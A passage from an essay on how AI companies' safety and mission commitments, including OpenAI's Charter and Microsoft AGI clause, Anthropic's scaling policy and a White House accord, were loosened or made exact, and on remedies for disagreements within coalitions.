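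Leaving is also far harder for some people than for others. A professor can withdraw their signature from a letter in an afternoon, but an engineer who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and now thinks the signers are right, would have to give up colleagues, a salary and any influence over what the company builds next.

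## Does more exact wording prevent the break?

An engineer who joined a laboratory for its reputation has little to cite if the laboratory changes course. A written promise that states when it applies and what the laboratory must then do ought to protect her better. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such promises, but by the end of April 2026 they had dropped or loosened the best known of them, in each case before anyone had established that the conditions applied.

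### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. The promise has several conditions, and a director who wants to keep competing needs to dispute only one of them.

The Charter quantifies closeness as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But if three directors put a rival's chance at 35, 50 and 65 percent, no test can show who is right. Waiting two years would show only whether the rival succeeded, not how likely its success had been. The Charter also leaves the terms of any help to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival couldn't tell whether OpenAI would lend it a few safety researchers or hand over its computers.

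The promise still gave cautious employees something the mission didn't. OpenAI wrote that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI, so helping a rival would not in itself count as failure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company the right incentives.

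OpenAI seems never to have invoked the promise. Its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, but they were trying to resolve the crisis over Altman, not responding to a rival's progress. The promise's conditions may never have been met, so OpenAI's failure to invoke it doesn't show that it was empty. Keeping it might also have raised antitrust problems. Felstead writes that when laboratories cooperate on safety, the possible concerns include agreements to restrict output or divide up a market. A company that stops competing with its main rival comes close to both. He adds that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if they would win.

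On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise, so it no longer offers to give way to anybody. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could justify a pause, but Altman doesn't say what would trigger one. He also commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he doesn't mention the old promise or explain why it is gone. Desmarais (2026) found the omission by comparing the two texts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*.

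The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and OpenAI has to publish it under its agreement with California. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles. Only one contains the promise, and neither establishes which takes precedence.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, which had a great deal of money at stake, also depended on AGI. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI arrived, so somebody had to decide when that was. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, tracks how the answer changed.

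| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Apparently the Charter's definition, based on the work a system can do | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify its declaration | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
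| April 2026 | Apparently no longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing: payments run through 2030 and a license through 2032 |

Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019. People accept a vague clause more easily when they don't expect anyone to invoke it soon. Once AGI looked closer, the clause threatened products that Microsoft had built on OpenAI's models.

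The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive in total. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. The figure was exact, but the test was whether systems had "the ability to generate" such profits, which is a forecast until the profits are made. The test also differed from the Charter's definition, because a system that did most human jobs but was sold at its running cost would fail it. OpenAI could therefore have delayed meeting the test by cutting its prices.

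The expert panel addressed another weakness of the earlier clause, which TechRadar describes as "a rather vague trigger pullable by OpenAI alone". With the panel, OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether it had reached AGI. But the panel could only check a declaration, and OpenAI still chose whether to make one. The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

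Six months later the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The companies had ended their dispute over the meaning of "AGI" by tying the payments to dates instead. This made the contract more exact and was sensible for the two businesses, but it removed a protection for the mission, because the clause had also kept AGI out of a commercial license, presumably for everyone else's benefit. The public was not represented in the negotiation.

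### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. The policy called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer quotes the original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

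Even this policy was exact only about the near future. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. The detailed part seems to have worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed software that blocks requests and answers about dangerous weapons, and it put the safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up this work. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but people probably do work harder on a safeguard when they can't launch a product without it.

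On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

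An exact threshold can still leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance a new model could help make a biological weapon. A dangerous model passes a quick test of biological knowledge 95 percent of the time, and a harmless one passes 80 percent of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50 to about 54 percent. A fail would lower it to 20 percent, but Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

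A policy therefore also needs a rule for doubtful results. Anthropic's practice was to add the safeguards when in doubt, which was practical when they were mostly filters. Stopping all training whenever a test was inconclusive would be far more disruptive, so much of the decision depends on the rule for doubtful results. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to make them easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's spirit. That counts in its favor, because a company that quietly redefines a threshold can still claim to have kept its promise.

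Anthropic's people also cited competition, which has little to do with measurement. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition". If competition was the main reason, better tests would not have preserved the promise.

A board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens once he hears them. Similarly, a promise to pause is valuable because a company can expect to be tempted to keep going, so that temptation is a poor argument for dropping the promise. But Odysseus's restraint left nobody else worse off, whereas a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones.

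Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now give laboratories' promises no weight, and ask why anyone else should commit to something that Anthropic can't. Anthropic replies that it always planned the policy as "a living document". GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirms that the first version committed the company to updating the policy regularly. An employee who relied on the pause would have had to read the terms for amending it just as carefully. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8, making nine in less than three years.

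The exact wording did make the change easy to see. Critics could identify the missing commitment at once, whereas people have argued for years about whether OpenAI has abandoned its mission. The dispute over Anthropic was about whether it was entitled to change its promise, not about what it had promised.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds published safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and risk reports every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review those reports with little or no redaction. Readers can use the reports to see how far the company falls short of its own recommendations, but falling short no longer obliges it to stop.

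### Dates for the White House accord

While those promises were getting looser, a vague agreement in Washington became more exact. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

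*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text contained four commitments and no dates. A government task force then took charge of the follow-up. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its own charter in October. On December 3, the task force agreed on dates with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

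Anyone can check on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor, but it is much less clear what the auditor should look for. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that controls should monitor models "around critical areas" so that the models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". The critical areas are not yet fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone has decided what counts as a failure.

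All six signers accepted the dates, so the extra precision doesn't seem to have driven away any supporters. The dates were easy to accept, because hiring an auditor is compatible with every reading of "safety" and nobody faces a penalty for being late. A definition of "critical areas" that restricted the use of AI to build better AI would be a harder test of whether supporters will accept precise wording.

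### Broad values for AI models

Companies also write goals for their models, and some of that wording is becoming broader. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and human agency. It kept firm limits but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. For instance, a rule against discussing lethal doses of medicine would hinder a poisoner, but it would also hinder a nurse who needs the information to keep patients safe.

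There is some evidence that exact rules can lead people to use less of their own judgment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe streets where planners removed signs and markings, which can reduce accidents because drivers pay more attention to each other. They also describe how applicants to American law schools used to visit campuses and work out what they wanted from a legal education. Once one ranking became dominant, applicants could rely on it instead of asking what "best" meant to them. Similarly, if a laboratory had an exact safety threshold, its staff might work toward passing the test and stop asking whether the model is dangerous.

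In both examples, though, people interpret the open wording. A model given a broad term may simply choose one meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this differs from a human decision because one model applies the same tendency in a vast number of conversations, users often treat its answer as final, and they usually have no procedure for appealing. In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of having people read every book. Parents can't question ChatGPT about a decision at a public meeting, as they can a librarian.

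The authority to interpret a broad value therefore moves to the companies that design and deploy the model, often without anyone deciding that it should. The answer may also depend on which model a person uses, as the study by He and colleagues suggests. Detailed rules would leave this authority with the companies, which also write the rules. But outsiders can object to a published rule before a model applies it, whereas they may learn what a broad value means only from the model's answers. A company could make its interpretation easier to challenge by publishing its models' answers to a set of contested cases, much as courts publish their decisions.

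### Remedies that don't depend on the wording

No wording can cover every case, so a coalition can also plan for disagreements among its members. The table compares five ways to do this. Most of the evidence comes from single cases, and none of the remedies has had a fair test on an AI laboratory's mission.

| Remedy | Step of the failure it addresses | Best evidence | Supporters it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
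| Name who interprets the goal | Nobody can settle a dividing decision | OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models, apparently without resistance | People who expect to lose under that person |
| Rehearse dividing decisions | Members wrongly assume that they agree | Very little: OpenAI's founders discussed openness early, but not control | People who dislike the answers |
| Set review dates | A company changes its promise just as the promise starts to matter | States without nuclear weapons lost leverage when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent | Recruits and donors who want a lasting promise |
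| Agree on exit terms | Members have too much invested to leave | Signers of open letters part easily, though they also commit little | Funders who fear paying for a rival |
| Appoint an outside arbiter | The losing side doesn't trust the verdict | A commission confirmed that the IRA had disarmed | Leaders who want to keep control |

Naming someone to interpret a goal works badly if they gain from the answer. OpenAI's board had the right to declare that AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft eventually negotiated away most of the consequences of such a declaration. The choice of interpreter can also break up a coalition by itself. In 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a company but fell out over who would control it.

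The easiest remedy is to rehearse hard choices in advance. Before starting work, each founder could write down separately whether the laboratory should publish a model that helps both attackers and defenders, and whether it should take money from an investor who refuses a cap on profits, and then they could compare answers. If two of them disagree, they can part early or go ahead knowing that they differ. The exercise can't bind anyone, because people may answer differently once billions of dollars are at stake. Altman does a little of this in his new principles, where he warns that OpenAI may have to give up some "empowerment" of users for more "resilience" against new dangers.

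A review date stops a company from amending a promise whenever it is most convenient. If Anthropic could have changed its policy only once a year and with six months' notice, it could still have dropped the pause, but employees and customers would have had time to object or leave. A company would also have to wait to correct a serious mistake in its policy, so the rule would need an exception for changes that make the policy stricter.

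Exit terms address the hold-up problem in Hart's theory of incomplete contracts. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares that she loses if she resigns this year. Her employer can weaken its safety policy knowing that resigning in protest would cost her that money. If her contract let her leave with the shares whenever the company removed a named commitment, she could afford to go, and the company would have to consider how many others might follow. Exact wording helps here because a court can easily check whether a sentence has been removed. Investors would probably dislike such a contract. The employees most worried about safety might also leave together, and the company would lose the people most likely to object next time.

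Outside arbiters can settle facts, such as whether the IRA had disarmed, more easily than arguments about how much danger to accept. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to find too many problems. Companies may also accept an arbiter most readily when its verdict no longer matters much to them. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, created their expert panel in the same agreement that let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after AGI.
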